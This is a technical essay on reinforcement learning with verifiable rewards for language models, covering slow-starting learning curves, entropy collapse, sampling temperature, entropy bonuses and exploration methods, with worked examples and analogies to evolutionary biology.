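A plateau like this can arise without any sudden insight. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each right with probability *q*, and only a complete solution earns a reward. The success rate is then J = qⁿ. Suppose also that one adjustable score *z* controls all the steps through q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that training follows the exact gradient. The score changes at the rate

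dz/dt = dJ/dz = n(1 − q)J

and the success rate therefore changes at the rate

dJ/dt = (dJ/dz)² = n²(1 − q)²J²

At low success rates, the speed of improvement scales with about the square of the success rate, J², so a model with a tenth of the success rate improves about a hundred times more slowly. This happens because rare successes give a weak signal, and because the same change in the score adds less to the success rate when the rate is low.

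For a task with eight steps that each start at a 30% success rate, this equation predicts that the model's overall success rate will stay below 1% for about 97% of the time it takes to reach 50%. After 90% of that time, the success rate is still only about 0.12%. Someone who stopped training then would probably conclude that the model could not learn the task, even though the model would succeed if the same training continued.

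This calculation assumes that all the steps share a single score, which is the most favourable case because every success then improves all of them at once. In real training the steps don't share a score, and optimisers change the size of the updates. Luck also matters when successes are so rare. With 1,024 rollouts per update, a model that gets each of eight steps right 30% of the time would produce one correct solution about every 15 updates. The calculation explains the shape of such a curve, but it doesn't predict how many training steps the plateau will last.

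The idealised calculation also shows why easier problems help. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, so about half of its groups of eight attempts contain a success. Suppose training uses two-step problems until each step succeeds 60% of the time and then switches to eight-step problems. In this calculation, the model reaches 50% on the eight-step problems in about 3% of the time it would need without the easier ones.

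This saving depends on steps learned on short problems carrying over to long ones. In the data-structure experiments, steps learned as single operations often did not carry over. This is a reason to begin with short combinations of operations, where a model can practise moving from one step to the next while still succeeding fairly often.

### Discovery or variation from outside?

Partial credit, easier problems and another model's solutions can all get training started, but they give the model different kinds of help. With partial credit, the model still writes every program, and the designers add information about which failures are closer to success. This changes the fitness of the model's variants but not their source, so the model can discover a complete solution that nobody showed it. Partial credit can also mislead, since a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests without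 being close to a solution.

Easier problems work in a similar way. The model writes the solutions, but the designers order the problems so that one skill leads to the next, and that order can reflect a lot of knowledge about the task. In the text-function experiment, the model learned from rewards for pairs that it had to use all the functions in a problem, which it could not have learned from rewards for single functions. Nesting five functions correctly is still the model's own discovery, because no training problem contained more than two.

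Solutions from another model are variation from outside, like the examples that primed Llama with checking habits. Reinforcement learning can still combine what the model has imported, but it should not be credited with the imported material itself. With all 21 functions in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the supervised warm-up accounts for about 40 of the final 50 percentage points.

Researchers can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of imitating outside solutions, meaning ones the model did not generate, by comparing the final model with the model just before reinforcement learning. If the recipe mixes outside solutions into the reinforcement learning itself, they also need a control model that imitates the same solutions without reinforcement learning.

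### What counts as new?

In the weakest sense, an answer is new if the model has never produced that exact sequence of tokens before. Almost any long answer is new in this sense, including one from the base model, and renaming a variable is enough to make a solution new. This kind of novelty therefore doesn't show whether training adds ability.

A new combination of existing skills is a more useful standard, if researchers state how many attempts the base model gets. The eight-step model in the example would need about 46,000 attempts for a 95% chance of one success. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce combinations that count as new when the base model gets around 1,000 attempts. The strongest evidence comes from the text functions, where the trained model's lead on five nested functions kept growing up to 1,024 attempts. ProRL's lasting lead on a few puzzles also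 supports this, though without a controlled set of skills.

The evidence is weaker for combinations that require a different approach. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, models trained to write programs that simulate motion could handle variations on the problems, with smaller gains on harder ones, and could merge skills they had learned separately. Their accuracy stayed near zero when the motion was qualitatively different, such as a perfectly repeating path, and required a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero on most mathematics tests that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that programs are easier to combine because one can join their parts directly, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning.

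A new elementary skill is one that the model could neither perform before training nor assemble from smaller skills. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning producing such a skill, and most could hardly have done so because they supplied the elementary skills in advance. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach both the functions and how to combine them, but they expect random exploration to be an inefficient way to learn complex functions.

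A model that has never seen the definition of func_16 could in principle work out what it does by guessing outputs and seeing which ones earn a reward. This is difficult because a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per rollout, and only about 0.01 bits on average if one guess in 1,000 is right. A written definition would provide all the information at once. Guessing can still work if the function is a familiar one under a strange name, because the model may soon try it. Training has then only connected the name to a skill the model already had.

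Which skills count as elementary also depends on how finely researchers divide them. One of the "single operations" in the algebra experiment adds two movements written in code. The model has to turn letters into digits, read the digits as a number in base 7, add or subtract, and reverse the first two steps. If a model learns this operation from rewards alone, one researcher might report a new elementary skill and another a new combination of four or five old ones. If researchers break skills down far enough, almost any new skill becomes a combination of old ones, because every answer consists of tokens that the base model could already write.

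## Why does training reduce the variety of a model's answers?

Training can find a new combination of steps only if the rollouts differ, but RLVR usually makes them more alike. Some of this narrowing is intended, because wrong answers should become rare. But training can also drop correct answers, even when they earn the same reward as the ones it keeps.

### Two correct answers with the same reward

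Suppose a model gives three answers to a problem. A and B are correct and C is wrong. If each answer has its own adjustable score z, the gradient of the expected reward J is

∂J/∂z_i = p_i · (R_i − J)

where p_i is the probability of answer *i* and R_i its reward. If A starts at 50%, B at 20% and C at 30%, then J = 0.7. An update with step size 1 raises A's score by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and B's by only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and it lowers C's by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The last column of the table shows what happens if training continues in very small steps.

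| Answer | Reward | Before | After one step | When C has fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 56.0% | 90% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 20.5% | 9% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 23.5% | 1% |
| Entropy | | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

A and B have the same advantage, but the gradient multiplies it by the answer's probability, so A, the more common answer, gains more. B's probability rises slightly at first, then falls as A displaces it. The reward does not favor this outcome, since any mixture of A and B without C would earn full marks.

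If training removed C and kept A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 2, entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.60, and the model would lose only wrong answers. The further fall to 0.36 comes from losing B. The exact optimum with a KL penalty keeps the 5-to-2 ratio, as shown earlier, and so does natural policy gradient, which in this example changes each score by the advantage alone. The loss of B therefore comes from the way ordinary training increases reward.

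### Losing an answer by chance

Small groups of rollouts add randomness. If B has a 20% probability, a group of eight rollouts contains no B 17% of the time. This rises to 47% when B's probability is 9%, and to 92% when it is 1%.

Suppose a group from the original model contains five copies of A and three of C. With GRPO's advantages and a step size of 1, the update lowers B from 20% to 16.7%, even though no rollout contained B. If two of the five copies of A had been B, B would have risen to 22.1%. As long as A is more common than C, every update from a group that contains only A and C makes B rarer, and the rarer B is, the more groups it is missing from. Once B falls to one in a million, a training run will probably never sample it again.

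In a population, selection would remove C and leave A and B in the same ratio, because their fitness is equal. Genetic drift would then change that ratio at random until only one was left. The chance that a neutral variant takes over equals its current frequency, so B would take over in about two out of seven populations. A's extra gain from being common matches neither process and is closer to positive frequency dependence, in which a variant does better the more common it is. The warning colours of some butterflies work this way, because predators learn to avoid a common pattern sooner than a rare one.

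Larger groups make it less likely that an answer is lost by chance, but common answers still have an advantage. Repeated runs from one base model could separate the two effects. Different correct answers should win in different runs if chance dominates, whereas the same answer should win each time if frequency dependence does. In Yang's short GRPO runs, the models lost about as much variety with groups of 16 rollouts as with groups of 4, which suggests that missed samples were probably not the main cause.

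GRPO stops narrowing the answers to a problem once the model always gets it right, although updates from other problems can narrow them further.

### Which updates lower entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general rule for the change in entropy after a small update:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p × advantage)

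Here η is the step size, and the covariance measures how strongly the update tends to favour choices that are already likely. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive. In the three-answer example the covariance is 0.029, so the predicted fall in entropy for a step of size 1 is also 0.029. Raising A reduces entropy by 0.025 and lowering C reduces it by 0.011, while raising B increases it by 0.007. The actual fall was 0.040, because the approximation is inaccurate for a step this large.

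Reinforcing a rare answer can therefore raise entropy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. As the correct answer's share grows to 50%, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, and it falls back to 0.33 when the share reaches 90%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves a similar result for its mixture of strategies, where entropy rises before it falls only if the more successful strategies start out underused.

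Cui and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole answer as one choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the rate at which entropy fell. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are usually right, so those problems probably reduce entropy the most. The derivation assumes a separate score for every choice, which a real model doesn't have. The resemblance is good evidence for the mechanism, though not the exact match claimed in the paper's abstract.

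A few tokens have most of the effect. In the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. Those few tokens contribute about twice the overall total, and the rest cancel about half of that. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also adds up the changes token by token and finds that, under GRPO, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

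### The trade between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming, with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score.

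They found that one curve described the relation between the two:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the formula predicts a maximum accuracy of *b* − *a*.

Suppose a model scores 20% when its entropy is 0.5 and 35% when it is 0.25. The formula then gives a = 0.41, b = 0.88 and a ceiling of about 47%. The score rose 15 points as entropy fell from 0.5 to 0.25, and would rise about 12 more with entropy falling from there to zero.

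Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the scores over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The formula predicts the score at a given entropy but not how quickly entropy will fall. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, so Cui and colleagues treated *a* and *b* as properties of the model and its training data.

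Entropy can also decline more gradually. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run with a search agent, a model that looks up information over several turns. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Only these two values come from the log, so the shape of the decline between them is unknown. Over the same steps, exp(H), the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, fell from 1.21 to 1.07. If Cui and colleagues' formula held for this agent, by step 250 it had made about 65% of the improvement that was available when the run began.

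### Is the ceiling a law?

The close fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in score. Both change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could fit the relationship well even if something else drove both. The exponential form is also hard to confirm at low entropy, where exp(H) is almost the same as the straight line 1 + H. At H = 0.2, for example, their values are 1.22 and 1.20.

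Cui and colleagues note that studies with other starting models, or with training data from outside the model, observed different patterns of entropy, and they don't claim that the relation is universal. They also attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models, not to reinforcement learning itself. Their experiments support this. When they restrained the updates on about 0.02% of tokens, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for ordinary GRPO. Across their modified runs, they saw no relation between the level of entropy they maintained and the score.

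*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives a mathematical argument that supports the shape of the curve but not the ceiling. If training steadily favours the more successful strategies in a large mixture, the gap between the current score and the best strategy's score is proportional to exp(H/κ). The constant κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, and κ = 1 gives Cui and colleagues' formula. But this result applies to the middle of training, when many strategies are still in use. Once only the best strategy remains, the score in this model is *b*, while Cui and colleagues' formula gives *b* − *a*. The derivation also uses the entropy of strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues measured the entropy of tokens.

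In other experiments too, progress often stops when entropy is exhausted. In one GRPO run in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the test score levelled off after about 175 steps, around the time that entropy was largely exhausted, which is consistent with the ceiling. A version that kept entropy stable continued to improve, so changing the training method can avoid the ceiling.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run that the formula doesn't fit. The experiment applied GRPO to models with different amounts of prior supervised fine-tuning. In the model fine-tuned for one pass, entropy fell from 0.078 to 0.049 during GRPO, and pass@10 rose from 74.8% at step 50 to a peak of 82.4%. In the model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes, entropy fell from 0.018 to 0.004, and pass@10 dropped from 52.7% to 17.6% between steps 50 and 200. Its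 success rate at one attempt also fell, from 8.5% to 2.0%.

In the heavily fine-tuned model, entropy and accuracy fell together, so a fitted *a* would have to be negative. The comparison with Cui and colleagues is not exact, because this experiment tracked "worst-token" entropy instead of the average over all tokens. The proposed explanation is that nearly identical rollouts earn nearly identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with almost no signal. That could explain why a collapsed model fails to recover, but not why this one got worse, since a model that receives almost no update should stay roughly where it is. The extra fine-tuning may have done other damage, with low entropy as a symptom.

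Comparisons between training methods further weaken the idea of a law. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-3B, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two modified versions of GRPO that Cui and colleagues introduced. Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but did not have the best accuracy. The plotted accuracies come from only 40 problems, so each problem counts for 2.5 percentage points, but a fuller evaluation at two model sizes led to the same conclusion. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studied training with few examples, several methods held entropy at a moderate level and still scored well below the best method.

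Reward can also rise without a fall in entropy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives a rule similar to the covariance result, in which reinforcing successful rollouts tends to lower entropy and penalising failures tends to raise it. An algorithm can therefore maintain entropy while reward improves by choosing which of these updates to use. Conversely, *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance. The fitted curve is best understood as a pattern that holds for standard recipes applied to ordinary base models. It can forecast the plateau within one such run, but it isn't a limit on every recipe.

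### Many wordings, few methods

Part of the reason entropy is a poor guide to performance is that it mixes different kinds of variety. If each answer uses one identifiable method, the entropy of whole answers splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(method) + H(wording, given the method)

If a model uses two methods equally often and always words each the same way, the entropy of its answers is 0.69. If it drops one method and words the other in eight equally likely ways, the entropy rises to 2.08, although the model now uses only one method.

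Average entropy per token can almost completely hide the choice of method. At 0.070 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total entropy of about 70, and a choice among ten equally likely methods accounts for only 2.3 of it. The model could lose nine of the ten methods while its average entropy fell from 0.070 to 0.068, a change too small to see on most training charts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAEC* that many of the other tokens are formatting or connecting words with little influence on the rest of the solution.

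The two kinds of entropy can move in opposite directions. In a simulation in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, the entropy of strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14, equivalent to a drop from 16 equally likely strategies to about 8.5, while the entropy of tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27. The simulation did not use a language model, so it shows only that this is possible.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) separates two kinds of variety in method, the variety of strategies that a model uses on one question and the extent to which its strategy depends on the question. A model that always uses algebra on one problem and always draws a diagram on another has no variety on either problem but still uses two methods overall. Losing the first kind mainly affects repeated attempts, while losing the second can reduce accuracy at a single attempt, because the model starts to apply its usual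 method where it doesn't work. In the paper's mathematical model, training eventually removes more strategy entropy than it can restore, and accuracy must then decline, whereas Cui and colleagues' formula predicts a plateau.

Low entropy also doesn't show whether a model is reliably right or reliably wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy. The locked problems described earlier are an extreme case, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt.

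*ReCo* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version designed to keep probability from concentrating on a few answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, entropy ended at 0.041 with GRPO and 0.164 with the modified version. The modified version also gave more diverse answers and covered more reasoning paths. In two worked examples, it used more varied approaches even though both models were right about equally often.

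Entropy and variety of method therefore rose together in this comparison, but the modification may have changed each separately. Even GRPO's final entropy of 0.041 per token adds up to about 41 over 1,000 tokens, far more than a choice among ten methods requires, so too little entropy can't explain the lost methods. To find out whether entropy predicts variety of method, researchers would need to sort correct answers by method in many models, including some with similar entropy.

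## Do temperature and entropy bonuses play the part of a mutation rate?

Developers can keep rollouts varied by raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Both controls look like a mutation rate. A population with too little mutation runs out of useful variants, and one with too much loses good genes faster than selection can preserve them. In RLVR, rollouts that are too similar earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to compare, while rollouts that are too random are nearly all wrong.

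### The price of rare tokens

Suppose one token has a probability of 10% at temperature 1 and another has the remaining 90%. The model samples the rarer token 2.5% of the time at temperature 0.6 and 13.8% at 1.2. If the only approach that works begins with that token, the model tries it more than five times as often at the higher temperature.

But raising the temperature proportionally increases the probability of the rarest tokens most, and most of those are mistakes. Suppose that at every position two wrong tokens, each with a probability of 0.025% at temperature 1, would ruin the answer. Their combined probability quadruples from 0.05% at temperature 1 to 0.2% at 1.2, while the probability of the useful token rises by less than half. The share of 1,000-token answers without such an error falls from 61% to 14%.

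The next table combines the two effects. An answer succeeds if it contains the useful token and no fatal slip.

| Temperature | Useful token | No slip in 1,000 tokens | Success, 1,000 tokens | Success, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 6.0% | 94% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 61% | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| 1.2 | 13.8% | 14% | 1.9% | Almost zero |

The best temperature is about 0.9 for the shorter answers and about 0.75 for the longer ones. The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, so a model that checks its work should tolerate more randomness.

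### Eigen's error threshold

Mutation has a similar upper limit, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971. Suppose that organisms copy a genetic sequence of *L* letters and get each letter wrong with probability *u*. A copy is then perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L

which is also the formula for an answer without slips. Suppose that the best sequence leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves, and that errors almost never recreate it. Its share of the population settles at

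(σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1, or roughly if u < ln(σ)/L.

When sequences are 1,000 letters long and the best one leaves ten times as many copies as its rivals (σ = 10), it makes up 56% of the population at an error rate of 0.0005 and only 4% at 0.002. Above about 0.0023 it disappears despite its copying advantage. A sequence twice as long can tolerate only about half the error rate.

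The effect of length carries over to language models, but the sudden disappearance does not. In Eigen's model each copy is made from an earlier copy, so errors accumulate, whereas each rollout starts afresh from the model's weights and does not inherit slips from earlier rollouts. At a slip rate of 0.0025, above Eigen's threshold in this example, 8% of 1,000-token answers would still have no slip. Slips do make rewarded rollouts rarer. For the 1,000-token answers in the table, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 cuts the share of groups of eight with at least one success from 39% to 14%. If a developer notices this before the updates have changed the model much, lowering the temperature restores the earlier success rate, but lowering the mutation rate in Eigen's model would not bring back a sequence that the population had lost.

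### What happened when researchers changed the temperature

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a middle temperature worked best. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, then compared three temperatures for one stage of mathematics training. The table gives average single-attempt success rates on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench.

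| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.0% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

Liu and colleagues also tracked temperature-adjusted entropy, the entropy of the probabilities after the sampler applies the temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, it started at about 0.15 and never reached 0.2. At 1.0, it started at about 0.4 and fell to 0.22. At 0.85, it rose from 0.26 to 0.38. They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps this entropy around 0.3.

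The evidence against a temperature of 0.6 is stronger than the evidence against 1.0, which scored only 0.1 points lower on AIME 2025 than a temperature of 0.85. The 0.3 rule for entropy is also approximate, since entropy in the best run rose through 0.3.

Two other teams also found 0.6 too low. In *Scaling Up RL*, a temperature of 0.6 made the early part of training unstable, and both the average reward and the AIME 2024 score fell. At 1.2, rewards started lower but rose steadily and overtook those of the 0.6 run. A high temperature also gave better results late in training, when the model was already strong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares 0.6 with 1.0, using groups of 16 rollouts. At 0.6, the model's entropy was either very low from the start or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. Entropy eventually fell at 1.0 as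 well, but the model learned more before that happened.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an Nvidia report on training one model in successive stages, higher temperatures also gave better accuracy on programming problems. The team tried 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and chose 1.0, but warned that a high temperature could make training unstable. In *Scaling Up RL*, the early instability occurred at the low temperature of 0.6, so a developer can't tell from instability alone whether to raise or lower the temperature.

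Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, got a very different result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with four rollouts per question. At a temperature of 0.6 the model reached 51.2% on the test questions, while at 1.0 it stalled at about 36.5%. Rewards for the same question varied much more at 1.0, and they conclude that the extra randomness made it harder for the model to learn what the correct solutions had in common.

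The slip calculation would not have predicted this, because the experiment limited answers to 200 tokens and short answers should tolerate a high temperature well. The limit itself may have caused the harm if a higher temperature produced more rambling answers that were cut off, but the experiment did not test that. The reward was also unusual, with 3 points for a correct answer, −0.5 for a completely wrong one and something in between for a near miss.

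Temperature can also make little difference. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.2. The higher temperature raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.5% to 67.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.1% to 66.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why is there no single best temperature?

The same temperature produces different amounts of variety in different models. Yue and colleagues found that, on AMC 2023, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. They had to raise the temperature to 0.9 to bring its entropy to 0.47, about what the base model had at a temperature of 0.6.

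High temperatures also harm some models more than others. The base model's accuracy fell at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became less coherent, while the trained model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. This may be why a high temperature still helped late in the Nvidia run. By then the model's probabilities were more concentrated, and a temperature of 1.2 may have added back variety without causing many errors.

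When training has several stages, the best temperature depends on what the previous stage did. *Nemotron-Cascade* used 0.6 for training on human preferences and instruction following, then 1.0 for mathematics, programming and software repair. The instruction stage lowered the model's entropy and shortened its reasoning. The mathematics and programming stages, at the higher temperature, brought entropy back to a normal level.

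Training can also cancel the effect of temperature. The sampler divides every token's score by the temperature, so a model trained at 1.2 could multiply all its scores by 1.2 and restore the probabilities it had at 1.0. If sampling rare tokens lowers the reward, the updates push the model towards larger scores. That would explain why entropy fell during the AceReason run at 1.0, and why *Scaling Up RL* found that a higher temperature only delayed entropy collapse. Bacteria exposed to a steady dose of radiation usually take longer to offset its effect, because they must first evolve better ways to repair their DNA.

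#### Letting rewards choose the temperature

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, adjust the temperature during training according to which rollouts succeed. Their method relies on each rollout having one temperature at which the model would have been most likely to write it. If each step offers two tokens whose scores differ by 2, a rollout that takes the less likely token at 10% of steps would be most likely at a temperature of about 0.91, and one that takes it at 20% of steps would be most likely at about 1.44.

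The program calculates how likely each rollout is under several candidate temperatures. Temperatures that make a rollout likely get a higher score if its advantage is positive and a lower score if it is negative. The program then samples the temperature for the next batch according to a running average of these scores. This needs no extra rollouts, because it reuses the ones that train the model.

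Dang and colleagues report that the method did better than fixed or scheduled temperatures on five mathematics benchmarks. In Lin and colleagues' comparison at 14 billion parameters, it averaged 68.0%, one point above ordinary GRPO. The method has a fairly close parallel in bacteria, where genes that raise the mutation rate can spread because they stay linked to the helpful mutations they have caused.

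### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus changes the objective from J to

J + λH

where *J* is the expected reward, *H* the entropy and λ the strength of the bonus.

The right strength for an entropy bonus depends on the length of the answers. Programs commonly average both the reward term and the entropy over tokens, so the bonus for a whole answer is roughly λ times the total entropy of its tokens. Suppose λ = 0.001 and the model could raise its average entropy by 0.3 per token. For a 1,000-token answer, this would increase the bonus by 0.3, equivalent to a rise of 30 percentage points in the success rate. For a 10,000-token answer, it would increase the bonus by 3, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A bonus that works well at the start of training can therefore become much too strong if answers grow longer. This calculation is simplified because GRPO also rescales rewards within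 each group and clips some updates.

The bonus also doesn't distinguish useful variety from mistakes. It encourages the model to consider several approaches at the start of a solution, but it encourages the model just as much to vary the last digit of a multiplication. The exact optimum makes the problem plain. With a KL penalty, each answer's probability is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor for reward. With an entropy bonus alone, it is

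π*(y) = exp(R(y)/λ) / Z

and the base model has dropped out. Every wrong answer has the same probability, whether it contains a small slip in arithmetic or 1,000 random tokens, and there are vastly more texts of the second kind. Training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum, but the bonus keeps pulling in that direction.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 67.0% without an entropy bonus, 67.8% with a coefficient of λ = 0.0001 and 66.7% with λ = 0.001. Raising the coefficient tenfold turned a small gain into a small loss, though results on individual benchmarks moved in both directions.

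*Scaling Up RL*, a paper from Nvidia, calls a fixed coefficient for the entropy bonus "notoriously brittle". The team tried applying the bonus only when entropy fell below a target, which slowed the collapse, but the target needed careful tuning. Their final recipe instead uses a small KL penalty, which also helped preserve entropy. The penalty is better suited to a model that already writes coherent solutions because it pulls the model back towards them, while the bonus pulls it towards random text.

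Entropy terms can work well in other settings, such as robot control. *FERPO* (2026) tests one whose strength is adjusted by a program during training. Over eight runs, the final return (the total reward in an episode) averaged 34.8 with the entropy term and 30.3 without it, a difference many times larger than the uncertainty in either average. A robot that moves a joint slightly wrong can often correct the error a moment later, so random variation probably harms its performance less than a wrong digit harms a mathematical solution.

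#### Is the bonus like recurrent mutation?

Mutation keeps harmful alleles in a population because it recreates them as fast as selection removes them. If an allele lowers its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* and mutation creates it at rate *u*, its frequency settles at about *u/s*. An entropy bonus similarly keeps a model producing some lower-reward answers. If a model has only two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, the ratio of wrong to right at the optimum is exp(−1/λ), where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus.

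Both balances depend on the strength of the source of variety relative to selection, but one is far more sensitive to it than the other. Doubling the mutation rate only doubles the frequency of the harmful allele, whereas doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the frequency of the wrong answer nearly 150 times, from 0.005% to 0.7%. The comparison with mutation therefore understates how carefully a developer must set the bonus.

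An entropy bonus is part of the training objective, so it acts as an additional selection pressure in favour of variety. Mutation, by contrast, occurs when organisms copy their genes, whether or not variety is useful.

### Adding variety only where it helps

Because adding randomness to every token can introduce errors, several methods try to apply it selectively. A simple option is to change the temperature within an answer. In the earlier example, suppose the useful token comes within the first 100 tokens, where the model chooses its approach. Sampling those tokens at a temperature of 1.2 and the other 900 at 0.8 gives a success rate of 10.7%, compared with at most about 6.6% for any single temperature. The benefit would shrink if the important choices came later in the answer.

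#### A higher ceiling for rare tokens

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lets rewarded tokens become common faster by raising the limit on how much their probability can rise within a batch. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%, so a token that starts at 0.1% needs at least 26 batches to reach 10%. With a limit of 40%, it would need at least 14. Common tokens gain little from the higher limit because their probabilities are already too high to rise by 40%.

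In *Scaling Up RL*, an upper limit of 40% gave the best AIME 2024 scores and reduced entropy collapse. The team also tested the lower limit, which controls how far an update can lower a penalised token's probability. Reducing it from 20% to 10% preserved more entropy but gave worse results, apparently because the model kept too many bad options.

Clipping matters only when a program makes several updates from one batch. The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* recipe makes a single update from each batch, partly to prevent entropy collapse, so the higher limit would have no effect there. Where clipping does matter, the higher limit means selection can spread a rare variant faster once it has succeeded, but it doesn't create variants or make the model sample more of them.

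#### Comparing cautious and adventurous rollouts

Lin and colleagues use temperature to test whether exploration helps on each problem. After a short warm-up, they sample one rollout at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. They compute the group's mean and standard deviation from all four rewards, but update the model only on the three high-temperature rollouts.

Suppose the cautious rollout fails and the three adventurous ones succeed. The mean reward is 0.75, and each adventurous rollout has an advantage of +0.58. If the cautious one succeeds and the others fail, each adventurous rollout has an advantage of −0.58. In ordinary GRPO, a group of three rollouts with the same reward would give no signal. But one cautious rollout is a very noisy standard of comparison. If the model solved a problem half the time at both temperatures, one of these two patterns would occur by chance in one group out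 of eight. Such errors cancel out only over many groups.

The method also gives more weight to some tokens than to others. At each position, it compares the next-token probabilities at temperatures 0.3 and 1.2 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. If two tokens' scores differ by 10, the leading token is almost certain at either temperature and the divergence is about 0.0001. If they differ by 2, it is about 0.055. If the scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature, and the divergence is zero again. The method therefore ignores a perfect tie, whereas a rule based on entropy would give that position the most weight. Some other methods do use entropy and update only the positions where the next token is most uncertain.

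| Method | Average, 14 billion parameters | Average, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Mixed temperatures, all tokens weighted equally | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Mixed temperatures, sensitive tokens weighted more | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Each step added between 1.2 and 2.4 points on the six mathematics benchmarks, more than the change from 0.3 to 1.2 did. DAPO, the best of the other methods tested, averaged 68.0% and 68.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method led the best alternative by 0.4 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with 16. The method may therefore have preserved more variety than the other methods as well as improving accuracy. The developer of these models had already trained them all extensively, so the gains don't show how the method would work on a model that has only been pretrained.

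#### Paying for novelty

Another approach gives extra reward to a correct answer that differs from the other correct answers in its group. Suppose that five of eight rollouts solve a problem by method A, one solves it by method B and two fail. With the usual rewards, all six correct rollouts have an advantage of +0.58. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for the rare method raises B's advantage to +1.39 and lowers A's to +0.38. This counteracts the tendency of ordinary training to favour correct answers that are already more common.

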